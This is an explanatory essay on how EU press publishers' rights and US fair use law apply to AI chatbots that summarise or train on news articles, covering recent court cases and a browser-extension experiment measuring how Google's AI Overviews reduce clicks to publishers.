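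The first case to test it against an AI system began with an article published by Like Company, which runs several Hungarian websites funded by advertising. In July 2023 its site about Lake Balaton reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. Someone later asked Google's Gemini chatbot to summarise the article. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, recounts that the answer described a special pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, and reported that critics feared for the animals. None of this was in the article. The invented figures were also inconsistent, since the answer gave the pool's volume as 1,000 cubic metres and a pool of that size would hold 1,875.

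Like Company sued Google in Budapest, alleging that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles and repeatedly reproduced them in answers between June 2023 and May 2024. The publisher relied on Article 15 and did not claim copyright in the articles. The Hungarian court referred the legal questions to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) describes the dispute as being about a text "partially identical" to the publisher's web page.

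In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, delivered on 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar treats grounding, but not training, as an online use of a press publication. The distinction fits how the two work, because only grounding fetches an article in response to a user's question. An advocate general advises the Court independently before it decides a case.

An answer that uses an article in this way doesn't necessarily infringe copyright. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), a press release about the opinion, it can infringe for either of two reasons. The chatbot may have reached the article unlawfully, in particular by getting round an effective technical barrier such as a paywall, or the answer may reuse the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to open the original. The publisher's separate right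 over making the article available to the public applies when the chatbot's answers do this systematically.

The right doesn't cover facts, because it is meant to protect what publishers invest in a publication without giving them a monopoly on the news. So a summary doesn't infringe merely because the reader no longer needs the article. A publisher can't object to a sentence saying that Kozsó hopes to import dolphins, even if that is all the reader wanted to know.

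Google had argued that publishers who leave their articles open to everyone implicitly agree to chatbots using them. Szpunar rejected this. He also thought the company behind a chatbot is responsible for infringing answers if they are inherent in its business model, or if it hasn't taken credible and effective measures against them. Under this test, a company may not be responsible for an occasional accident. Hong reported for Courthouse News that a judge at the hearing asked whether Google accepted that a model might reproduce text it had memorised. Google's lawyer conceded that nobody could completely rule it out, but said there was no evidence of it in this case. Szpunar thought Google seemed to have suitable measures in place.

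Like Company's own example probably fails his test. Its articles were free to read, so there was no paywall to get round, and a pool that Gemini made up can't be the article's form of expression. A publisher in this position may have a good complaint about accuracy, but Article 15 doesn't cover that.

Szpunar considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on these articles. He answered them anyway, but warned that some of his views on such matters were provisional. He thought EU law generally permits training on protected works under an exception for text and data mining, unless the publisher has opted out.

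The opinion doesn't bind the Court, which had not ruled by early December 2026. Digital Policy Alert's case tracker, *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*, lists the case as under deliberation. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) suggests that a ruling against Google could force it to pay publishers and could help small sites survive. That may be too hopeful, because under Szpunar's test Google could avoid paying by keeping its answers more strictly to facts.

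*Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (2026), a paper that Google funded, interprets the right more narrowly, arguing that grounded summaries fall outside Article 15 if they paraphrase and stay within "very short extracts". Szpunar doesn't accept that paraphrasing alone is a defence. The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, is more worried about a hasty ruling than about this publisher. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that such a ruling could push Europe towards an economy of licences and AI services run by foreign multinationals, without ensuring that creators consent or get a fair share of the money.

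### Can publishers use the right to bargain?

A publisher's right to refuse is worth money only if the publisher can afford to use it. Szpunar wrote that his reading leaves publishers "in a strong bargaining position", because chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news accurately. Thibault Schrepel, who writes on competition law, thinks this is the opinion's weakest point. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counted 34 passages in which Szpunar makes a claim about the market, such as the cost of licensing, 18 of which cite no source. He accepts that the lack of a source doesn't make those claims wrong.

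Schrepel's main objection concerns what happens to each side if they fail to agree, which economists call the outside option. Szpunar himself noted that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may disappear from the search results that bring it readers. Schrepel argues that if Google loses one publisher, it can base its answers on another's articles.

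The rule that copyright doesn't protect facts makes this worse for publishers. If the city newspaper blocks Google's bots, Google can still get the 11 schools and the legal limit from a rival that has lawfully rewritten the lead story. Only a publisher with something nobody else has, or a large group of publishers acting together, can withhold the news. The objection is weaker for companies that don't run a major search engine, because blocking OpenAI's crawlers doesn't affect a site's position on Google.

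The Court may not share Szpunar's optimism either. In a May 2026 case about Meta, it recognised that publishers are in a weak position and depend on platforms, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Rebalancing imbalances in the Digital Economy*. It allowed countries to require platforms to negotiate, and to forbid them from making publishers less visible during the talks. Szpunar advised the Court to accept a similar Belgian law 16 days after his opinion on Gemini. He thought a country may supervise the negotiations and make platforms hand over the information needed to set a price, as long as both sides remain free not to sign, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026).

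### Substitutive summaries in American courts

No American law gives publishers an equivalent right, so they have to rely on ordinary copyright. They claim that some AI answers are substitutive summaries, which follow an article so closely that they can replace it. American judges have ruled on such claims mostly at an early stage, when they decide only whether the publisher could win if its allegations were true.

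In April 2025, in the first important ruling, Stein dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit news organisation, that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot had produced unlawful abridgements of its articles. According to *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries* (Diab, 2026), Stein looked at about a dozen pages of summaries and found that they differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure. Many were bullet points or short paragraphs. Diab, a law professor, finds it hard to see any obvious difference between these summaries and the answers that ChatGPT and Perplexity now give about the news. If he is right, the ruling's reasoning would protect most AI answers.

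Six months later Stein let novelists, including George R. R. Martin, proceed with a claim about ChatGPT's summaries of their books. The summaries used Martin's setting, plot and characters, which are protected because he invented them. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag objected that the same reasoning would make Wikipedia's plot summaries infringing. The decision gives newspapers little help, because reporters don't invent the events they describe, and copyright doesn't protect facts.

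Publishers had more success in *Advance Local v. Cohere*. Fourteen of them, including Condé Nast, the *Guardian* and the *Los Angeles Times*, sued Cohere, a Canadian company that advertised its Command models partly as a way to get the latest news. Cohere asked the court to dismiss the part of the copyright claim about summaries that substitute for the articles, arguing that Command put facts into new sentences. Judge Colleen McMahon refused on 13 November 2025.

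The publishers had supplied 75 examples, of which they said 50 included verbatim copies and 25 mixed copied phrases with close paraphrase. When an investigator asked Command about "the unknowability of the undecided voter", it allegedly returned eight of the ten paragraphs of a *New Yorker* article with tiny changes. McMahon thought a jury should decide whether such answers had taken too much. She also wrote that there was "no question" that Cohere could republish the underlying facts.

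Her ruling is narrower than it may seem, because nearly all the examples she discussed contained copied wording. A summary that repeats eight paragraphs is really a copy, and she didn't have to decide whether a paraphrase with no copied phrases would infringe. She also didn't rule on fair use, and Diab wrote in February 2026 that no court had yet considered whether that defence protects AI summaries that resemble their sources.

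McMahon also rejected Cohere's complaint that the answers had gone to the publishers' investigators and not to ordinary users. She reasoned that infringement in a chatbot is hidden from view, so a publisher may rely on its own tests at this stage. This makes it easier for a newspaper to begin a copyright case over an AI answer than for a person to begin a libel case over one, because the person must also show that somebody else read the answer. The case was still going in June 2026, when a judge ordered the publishers to give Cohere their policies on using AI in their newsrooms (Weld, 2026, *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*).

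In December 2025, Stein ruled on Ziff Davis's claims in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). He let the allegations about infringing answers proceed but rejected the argument that ignoring robots.txt amounts to breaking through a technical barrier, according to Barry Sookman's legal commentary *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*. Perplexity, which the *Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* are suing, has argued that any infringing answer results from what the user typed. It called the newspapers' own prompts "highly atypical, litigation-driven", according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026). Szpunar's approach would make this defence harder, because he looks at the provider's business model and safeguards.

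In the authors' case, OpenAI has also argued that copying is very rare. MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026) quotes OpenAI's figure that at most 0.00007% of ChatGPT conversations, or about seven in ten million, reproduced text from the authors' books. The figure may be a poor guide to how often chatbots copy news, because a chatbot that answers from a web page has the article's text in its input, but it has to reproduce a book from what it learned in training.

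### One article and three answers

Suppose the city newspaper publishes this item about the lead tests:

> Eleven of the city's 40 public schools have more lead in their tap water than the law allows. The worst reading came from Hillside Primary, where water from a drinking fountain painted with cartoon frogs had four times the legal limit. Caretakers taped a bin bag over it on Monday, and by Tuesday somebody had drawn a frog on the bag. The water utility's director said replacing the pipes would take until March. Until then, the children of Hillside will drink from bottles stacked where the coats used to hang.

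A parent asks a chatbot about lead in the city's schools, and it finds the item. One possible answer is a list of facts:

> - 11 of 40 public schools exceed the legal limit for lead in tap water.
> - The highest result, four times the limit, was at Hillside Primary.
> - Pupils at Hillside are getting bottled water.
> - The utility expects to finish replacing the pipes in March.

This summary is almost certainly lawful in the United States, because it leaves out the frogs and the coats, is worded differently from the article, and resembles the bullet points that Stein allowed. It also passes Szpunar's test, because it repeats only facts.

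The second answer paraphrases the item sentence by sentence:

> The tap water in 11 of the city's 40 public schools contains an illegal amount of lead. Hillside Primary had the highest result, four times the permitted level, from a frog-themed drinking fountain. Staff covered the fountain with a bin bag on Monday, and a day later someone had drawn a frog on the bag. The director of the water utility says new pipes won't be ready before March. In the meantime, Hillside's pupils will drink bottled water, which is piled up where they used to hang their coats.

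The answer follows the reporter's choice and order of details, right down to the closing image, although it shares hardly any of the phrasing and each detail alone is a fact that anyone may report. This is close to what Comline did, so an American court could well find it substantially similar, although McMahon's ruling doesn't settle the point. The newspaper's case looks stronger still under Szpunar's test, because the item's way of telling the story is recognisable in the paraphrase and nobody who has read the paraphrase needs the original. Google or OpenAI could still reply that this was a rare failure of otherwise good safeguards.

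The third answer quotes the item's second and third sentences, which make up 41 of its 90 words, or 46%. That is well above the 20% that the court excused in *Nihon*, and the quoted sentences include the liveliest part of the item. In the United States, the chatbot's maker would therefore probably have to rely on fair use.

The outcome under Article 15 is less obvious. The expression is clearly the newspaper's, but the extract doesn't say how many schools are affected or when the pipes will be replaced, so many readers would still need the article. The company might also argue that two sentences count as a very short extract, since the directive sets no word limit. If the newspaper owns the reporter's copyright, it would do better to sue for ordinary copyright infringement. In *Infopaq* (2009), a case about a Danish media-monitoring firm, the EU's highest court held that even 11 consecutive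 words can be protected if they express the author's own creativity.

If the chatbot had got round a paywall to read the item, even the bare list of facts could infringe copyright under Szpunar's approach, although a rival reporter with a subscription could print the same list freely. In the United States, breaking through a paywall can violate a separate part of copyright law, but the list itself would remain lawful. A newspaper that had only posted a robots.txt file would have no claim under that part of the law before Judge Stein, and it isn't clear that the file would count as an effective barrier in Europe.

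The parent would probably be content with the list of facts. It covers Hillside and the pipes, and a longer one could name all 11 schools without infringing copyright. Diab points out that many AI answers also draw on several sources, which makes any one article's expression less likely to be recognisable in them. Such an answer could keep her from visiting any of the papers it drew on, and none of them would have much of a copyright claim over it.

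## Training on news articles and harm to their market

When a company trains a model on an article, it copies the whole text, even if none of the model's answers resemble it. Szpunar reads EU law as generally allowing this unless the publisher has opted out. American law has no exception for training, so AI companies there rely on the four-factor defence of fair use.

### The four factors

The Supreme Court applied the factors to a news magazine in *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985). *The Nation* had obtained former president Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs and rushed out an article quoting about 300 words of them, just before *Time* was due to run an extract it had agreed to pay for.

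The first factor is the purpose and character of the use. *The Nation* was reporting news, which the statute favours, but it was also trying to profit from beating *Time* to the story. Judges now ask mainly whether a use is transformative, meaning it adds something new or serves a different purpose from the original. The second factor is the nature of the copied work. Judges allow more copying from factual works than from fiction, and more from published works than from unpublished ones. The third is the amount copied. The 300 words that *The Nation* copied were a tiny part of Ford's book, but the Court regarded them as its heart.

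The fourth factor in deciding fair use is the effect on the market for the copied work or on its value. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), *The Nation* had published quotations from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir before *Time* could run its licensed extract. *Time* dropped the extract and refused to pay the last $12,500. The Supreme Court ruled against *The Nation* and called the fourth factor "undoubtedly the single most important", though later decisions have also stressed the first, the purpose and character of the use.

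Transformation and market harm will probably decide whether AI companies may train on news under fair use. The second factor, the nature of the work, helps the companies because articles are published and mostly factual. The third, the amount copied, would normally hurt them because they copy whole articles, but courts have excused complete copies when the purpose required them and the public never saw them.

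Publishers allege three kinds of market harm. AI answers may replace the articles they draw on, cheap AI-written text may flood the market for news, and AI companies may owe unpaid licence fees. Cannibalisation refers to the first, although publishers often bring up all three together.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft copied

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and its case is now one of about a dozen combined before Judge Stein in Manhattan. The other news plaintiffs are eight daily newspapers, including the *New York Daily News* and the *Chicago Tribune*, along with Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept, an online news outlet. On 4 September 2026 both sides asked Stein for summary judgment, a decision without a trial.

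According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, the publishers say the companies infringed more than 10.8 million works. The *Times* accounts for 6,030,928 of them, published between 1928 and 2024. OpenAI replies that the publishers' experts found only 6.3 million of the works in its training data.

OpenAI collected many of the articles from web pages, some of them through Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of billions of pages. It also obtained a collection of more than 1.8 million *Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, which a research consortium distributed under a licence for non-commercial language research, education and technology development. The publishers also allege that Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy of the index behind its Bing search engine and ran a secret crawler for it, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment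 brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026).

For training copies, the *Times* asks Stein for judgment now only on articles where 80% of the three-word sequences appear in the companies' copy and the two texts also share a run of 16 words. A jury would consider the rest.

The publishers also want damages counted per article rather than per newspaper issue. The statutory minimum is normally $750 per infringed work, so it would total about $4.7 billion if all 6.3 million articles qualified separately.

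### Is training a transformative use?

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled that training AI on copyrighted books was fair use in the cases before them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the maker of the Claude chatbot for training on their books. Judge William Alsup called the training "transformative—spectacularly so" and held that Anthropic could lawfully buy printed books, scan them and train on them. His fair use ruling did not cover the permanent library of more than seven million pirated books that Anthropic kept. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, roughly $3,000 a book, so an appeals court is unlikely to review Alsup's ruling on training.

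Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He too found the training highly transformative, but he thought such training would still be unlawful in many cases because of the harm to authors' markets. Meta won because the 13 authors had offered too little evidence of that harm. The ruling covers only those authors, and Chhabria left open a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated books with others while downloading them.

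A third case went the other way. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a judgment. A startup, Ross Intelligence, wanted to sell a rival search tool. Its contractors turned thousands of headnotes into legal questions and paired each question with passages from judgments that answered it well or badly. Ross trained its system on the resulting memos, about 25,000 in all. Its customers never saw a headnote, because the tool returned only passages from the judgments, which have no copyright.

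In 2025 Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as the trial judge in Delaware, held that Ross's use of 2,243 Westlaw headnotes was not fair use. On 29 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia agreed. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, wrote that Ross had aspired to compete directly with Westlaw and had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first American appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The ruling binds federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not Judge Stein.

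Montgomery-Reeves described the dispute as an ordinary copyright case and noted that Ross's system was not generative AI, which gives OpenAI a way to distinguish its own case. Madigan (2026) and other rights holders still see the ruling as a warning, as he argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The ruling weakens the common defence that training can't compete with the copied work if users never see it. Ross's users never saw the headnotes, but Ross lost because it had trained a rival product on them. OpenAI's better reply is that Ross built a single-purpose substitute for Westlaw, while people use ChatGPT to write code and translate letters as well as to ask about the news.

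The *Times* disputes that training is transformative. It also argues that Alsup and Chhabria had no evidence that AI output competed with the authors' work, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026).

### When an answer replaces the article

The appeals court whose rulings bind Stein considered whether Google's book search replaced the books in *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015). Google had scanned millions of books without permission so that people could search them and see snippets a few lines long. The court accepted that snippets would sometimes cost an author a sale. In one of its examples, a student who needs the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio finds it in a snippet and no longer needs the book. The court didn't count that loss, because the student took a fact, which the author doesn't own.

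The parent asking about lead in the school taps is in much the same position as the student. If she reads a bare list of facts instead of visiting the newspaper's site, the lost visit doesn't count under the fourth factor, by the reasoning in *Authors Guild*. It would count if the answer also copied the reporter's expression, such as the frogs and coats. The publishers' biggest legal difficulty is therefore that a real loss of readers to AI answers can carry little weight in a fair use case.

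OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), its brief against the news publishers, relies heavily on this precedent. The company argues that ChatGPT almost never shows users the publishers' wording. Its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 that repeated the articles at issue word for word, about one in 830,000. By OpenAI's account, the publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts and some non-public models to try to extract the works, but got parts of fewer than 2.6% of them, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of those. In the Google case, the plaintiffs' researchers had recovered 16% of a book.

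If ChatGPT handled a billion conversations a day, a rate of one copied passage per 830,000 conversations would produce about 1,200 a day, still far too few to replace a newspaper. A more serious problem with this rate is that a search for verbatim text misses close paraphrases, such as the answer that retold the frog story sentence by sentence.

The publishers point instead to the products' purpose, quoting Microsoft's lead counsel, who described chatbots as "actually designed to answer your question" rather than supplying links, according to MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026). They also cite Microsoft records showing that people clicked through to the publishers' sites less often from its Copilot assistant than from ordinary Bing search. The public version of their brief blacks out the size of the difference.

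OpenAI hired the economist Avi Goldfarb, who studied individual users and found that starting to use ChatGPT had no effect on their visits to the publishers' sites. OpenAI adds that the publishers' experts criticised his method but offered no data analysis of their own. The publishers reply that a company claiming fair use has to prove there was no harm. Goldfarb's finding and Microsoft's records could both be right, because people may click less from a chatbot's answer than from a page of links but still visit news sites as often as before by other routes.

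OpenAI's other argument is that the articles are old. More than 95% of the *Times* works in the case were published before OpenAI was founded in 2015, and two-thirds before 1981. A model trained on a 1975 article could somewhat reduce use of the *Times* archive, but would hardly reduce visits to the paper's current news.

The replacement argument is therefore stronger against grounding, which can fetch an article within hours of publication. OpenAI defends its grounding feature, which it calls Browse, as a way of extracting facts. It says that more than 96% of the alleged copies were Bing search results with short snippets, and that it never requested the pages themselves. In their September motion, the publishers press their grounding claims only against Microsoft because they are waiting for Stein to rule on their request for sanctions against OpenAI.

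The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also separates the two uses. In a brief supporting neither side, it argued that training was probably fair but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). An earlier decision from Stein's court, *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), supports the second point. The judge ruled that a media-monitoring firm could not rely on fair use when it crawled news sites and sent its customers extracts.

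### A flood of cheap articles

Dilution is harm from AI text that copies nobody's wording but is so cheap and plentiful that it takes buyers away from human writers. For example, someone who reads an AI-written website about her town might never look for the local newspaper's site. Dilution differs from cannibalisation because the AI text needn't draw on any particular article.

Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about whether diluting a market with AI-written works counts as harm. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schools produce competitors by teaching children to write well. Chhabria rejected the comparison because no schoolchild can write countless books in a few hours. He expected dilution to decide many cases and said that markets for news might be especially vulnerable.

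The news publishers have taken up his suggestion. They calculate that generating a million 500-word news-style articles would cost about $6,800 at OpenAI's published prices, or less than a cent per article. They give the example of Prism News, which they say has four employees and runs 200 AI-written publications, some posing as local newsrooms.

The US government opposes the dilution argument. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on 1 September, argues that training and output are separate uses, so harm from what a model later writes can't make the training unlawful. Even for output, it would count only harm from text that substantially resembles the copied work. The brief is only advisory. It appears to be the government's first in any of the AI training cases, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times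 Copyright Case* (2026).

The brief gives the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. On Chhabria's logic, the department argues, Didion would have owed Hemingway money every time she published. Chhabria's answer to Alsup applies here too, because one novelist can't flood a market. Another part of the government, the Copyright Office, appeared to endorse dilution in a May 2025 report, which the department dismisses as poorly reasoned. The copyright scholar Sag sides with the department and stresses that Chhabria's remarks were not necessary to his decision, so they aren't binding.

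Causation is another weak point for the publishers. A model trained on other text might write nearly as many passable stories about a town council, in which case the competing stories would come from language models in general and not from copying the *Times*. The publishers could answer that, under the fourth fair use factor, courts also consider what would happen if everybody did the same. A model trained on no journalism would probably write much worse news, but nobody has measured how much worse.

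### The licence fee

Counting every lost fee as market harm would rule out fair use altogether, because anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a fee. It would also be circular, since no fee is due if the use is fair. Courts in New York therefore count only fees from licensing markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), an oil company's scientists had photocopied journal articles for their files. The court counted the lost fees because a clearing house was already selling permission to make such copies.

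Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost licensing fees for AI training as market harm. Judge Bibas had counted harm to a potential market for AI training data in the Ross case. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, tells Judge Stein that robust licensing markets for training already exist. The *Times* has licensed its work to an AI company.

In New York, lost licence fees may be the best harm for publishers to claim, because they can prove it with signed contracts and don't have to show that they lost readers. The $12,500 that *Time* didn't pay was also a licence fee, though it was for words that readers would have seen.

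The Justice Department warns that if training required licences, only the largest technology companies might be able to afford it, and most of the money would go to old publishers with big archives. It takes no position on whether a licensing system would be workable. It also notes that publishers could still sell access to paywalled or real-time articles if training were fair use. For a newspaper valued mainly for today's reporting, those sales may matter more than payment for old stories.

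### No ruling yet

Stein has not decided whether any of this was fair use. On 23 October the publishers opposed the companies' motions, arguing in 76 pages that neither training nor grounding is fair use and that they never implicitly licensed either, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). On 6 November Stein allowed 56 outside briefs, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). By late November, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, a page OpenAI keeps up to date, still listed no fair use decision.

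That page also records that the plaintiffs withdrew a study in October after OpenAI pointed out that their lawyers had funded it without saying so. If Stein finds that the important facts are in dispute, he can send some or all of the case to trial, possibly in 2027. The losing side will almost certainly appeal.

### Could a newspaper copy its rival's archive?

Suppose a city newspaper copies all 400,000 articles in a rival's online archive to train a tool that drafts local stories. Its reporters check the drafts, and the tool never repeats the rival's wording.

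Fair use applies equally to newspapers and AI companies, so the paper could cite Alsup and Chhabria, who found training transformative. The rival would cite Ross. Both papers sell news to the same town, and the tool is meant to produce more of it, so the paper's position is closer to Ross's than to OpenAI's. It would probably lose in Philadelphia, while in New York the question is open and much would depend on whether the rival already sold its archive for AI training. The paper's position would be worse if it had broken the terms of a subscription to get the articles, since Alsup's ruling shows that a judge can excuse the training and still condemn the way a company got its copies.

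OpenAI would have the better defence because of the other things its models do, even though its system answers questions about the news for far more people than the paper's tool could reach. That is a strange result for anyone who thinks a company's duties should depend on what its service does, because the service that competes with more newspapers would have more freedom to copy them.

A judge could look at each use of a work separately. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court considered one use of Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, licensing it to a magazine, rather than whether the portrait was transformative in general. It found that this use served much the same purpose as the photograph Warhol had worked from. Under that approach, a judge could find that training a general model is fair use but that fetching a news article to answer a question about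 the news is not.

Under the same-rules argument, OpenAI and the city newspaper should face the same test, but that doesn't settle how strict the test should be. If OpenAI wins a broad ruling, the newspaper will have a strong argument for training on the archives of its rival and the *Times*. Small newsrooms might welcome that, since they could build tools without licences they can't now afford. If the publishers win, the newspaper will need permission too, and it may end up renting a model from one of the few companies that could pay for the licences.

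## What experiments show about clicks

An AI answer cannibalises a newspaper when someone who would have visited the newspaper's site reads the answer instead. To measure the loss, a researcher has to compare the visits a site gets with the visits it would have got without AI answers.

Three parents might read the same AI Overview about lead in the city's school taps. Without it, one would have opened the newspaper's article and another would have read only the two lines of text under the link. The third would not have searched at all if she hadn't got used to Google answering her questions. Only the first is a lost reader, so a newspaper that counted all three would overstate its loss.

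For the same reason, the number of zero-click searches is a poor measure of how many readers AI summaries take from the news. SparkToro, a market research firm, estimates that as much as 68% of US Google searches ended without a visit to a public website in the first four months of 2026, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. But people have long used Google to check the weather or find a phone number, and many of those searches never led to a website.

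AI answers can change what a site gets from search by changing how often people click, how often they search, and how much each click is worth. Publishers mostly talk about clicks per search, which they expect to fall. Google argues that people search more when they get better answers, and that those who still click are more interested in what they find. If Google is right, a site could gain from AI answers even though a smaller share of searches leads to a click.

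Research on older services gives Google's argument some support. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) describes a study which found that people in Spain read about 20% less news overall after Google closed its news service there in December 2014. Google's headlines had apparently been sending readers to articles they wouldn't have found on their own. But an AI Overview tries to answer questions that a headline mostly leaves open.

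### Browsing records from 2025

The best-known early figures come from the American research organisation Pew Research Center, which tracked a panel of users' browsing in March 2025. According to Fortune (2025), 18% of the panel's Google searches produced an AI summary. Users closed the page without following any link just over a quarter of the time when it had a summary, and 16% of the time when it didn't. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview* (2026) reports the same rates. Users very rarely clicked on links inside the summaries, though that paper counted such a click only if the next page matched one of the first three links.

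The paper reports what people did and makes no causal claim. Google shows Overviews for some kinds of question and not others, and people who ask how lead gets into tap water may click less than people who type a shop's name, with or without a summary. PPC Land reports that Google rejected Pew's findings on similar grounds, blaming "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". Finding out how much of the gap the summaries caused required removing them and seeing whether people clicked more.

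### An experiment that hid the summaries

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, did this with an extension for Google's Chrome browser. They recruited Americans who used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The extension admitted only people who, in the previous 20 days, had visited Google at least 10 times and been to at least 25 different sites, on at least 10 separate days. This kept out people who used their computers mainly to fill in surveys.

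The 1,065 people who qualified took part for two weeks each, between 7 January and 10 February 2026. The extension randomly assigned them to three groups. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed each AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. In a survey at the end, over 95% of people in the control group and the group without Overviews said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

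Google produced an Overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, the control group, with Overviews, made 0.38 organic clicks per search and the group without them made 0.61, so the Overviews cut organic clicks by about 38%. These figures include clicks on links inside an Overview, which supplied about 8% of all clicks, according to a later article by Agarwal and Sen. Clicks on advertisements, which earn Google money, didn't measurably change.

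These searches ended without a click 72% of the time with Overviews and 54% of the time without them. Overviews therefore account for a quarter of the zero-click searches in which they appeared, and the rest would have ended without a click anyway.

When Google would not have shown an Overview, the extension had nothing to hide, and the two groups clicked at similar rates, 0.63 times per search in the control group and 0.66 in the other. This is good evidence that the extension itself didn't change how people browsed. Within the control group, people clicked 0.38 times per search when an Overview appeared and 0.63 times when it didn't, a gap much like Pew's. Hiding the Overviews raised the lower figure to 0.61, so nearly all of the gap came from the Overviews and very little from differences between the questions. Google's objection to Pew's method was reasonable, but accounting for it would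 have made little difference in this sample.

Agarwal and Sen revised the paper in June, changing the numbers slightly. PPC Land reports that in the new version, Overviews appear on 41% of searches and reduce clicks by 39.8%, from 0.62 to 0.37.

### Which clicks disappeared

The loss came almost entirely from Overviews at the very top of the page, where Google put more than four in five of them. People made 0.32 clicks per search with the Overview there and 0.60 without it. When the Overview came lower down, hiding it made no difference to clicks. Google chooses the position, so searches with an Overview at the top may differ from those with one lower down, and the experiment can't show that moving an Overview down would restore the clicks.

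The first ordinary result lost the most clicks. It got 0.12 clicks per search when an Overview appeared above it at the top of the page, compared with 0.23 when the extension hid the Overview. A newspaper whose articles usually appear at the top of Google's results therefore has more to lose than one whose articles usually appear further down.

The June revision also sorts searches by purpose, according to PPC Land. Searches for information made up 71% of the total, and hiding Overviews added 0.26 clicks to each one that would have had an Overview. The researchers found no clear effect on searches for a particular website or on searches by people who wanted to buy or do something, but they had far fewer of these to study. A reader who searches for the city newspaper by name will probably still reach its site, but one who searches with a question about the water may not.

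The effect was about the same for men and women. It was larger for people over 37 (about 0.32 clicks per search) than for younger people (0.18). It was also larger for people who had said they were comfortable using AI tools.

### More searches and happier users?

Overviews could make up for the lost clicks if they led people to search more. Over the two weeks, the control group averaged 98 searches per person and the group without Overviews about 93. The difference is well within what chance could produce, and the sample is too small to rule out a real difference of 10 or 15 searches in either direction. Total clicks are more informative because they include clicks from any extra searches. On searches that would normally show an Overview, the control group made about 16 clicks per person, and the group without Overviews made 7.6 more per person.

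Two weeks may be too short for people to change their habits. Someone who learns over a year that Google answers difficult questions might start asking more of them, and this experiment couldn't detect that.

In the final survey, the control group and the group without Overviews gave almost identical ratings, about 4 out of 5, for satisfaction with Google, the quality of information and how easy it was to find. Agarwal and Sen conclude that Overviews take traffic from publishers without measurably improving people's experience. That describes the ratings fairly, but most participants hadn't noticed that anything was missing, and people can save time without knowing it. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) cites two randomised experiments in which AI search tools halved the time people needed for a task, with similar accuracy when the model was right. Overviews may therefore have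 a benefit that a satisfaction survey wouldn't measure.

### What happened in AI Mode

People whom the extension sent to AI Mode clicked even less. Across all searches, they made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.52 in the control group and 0.64 in the group without Overviews. Agarwal and Sen counted each AI Mode conversation as one search, including any follow-up questions, so the rate per question is probably lower.

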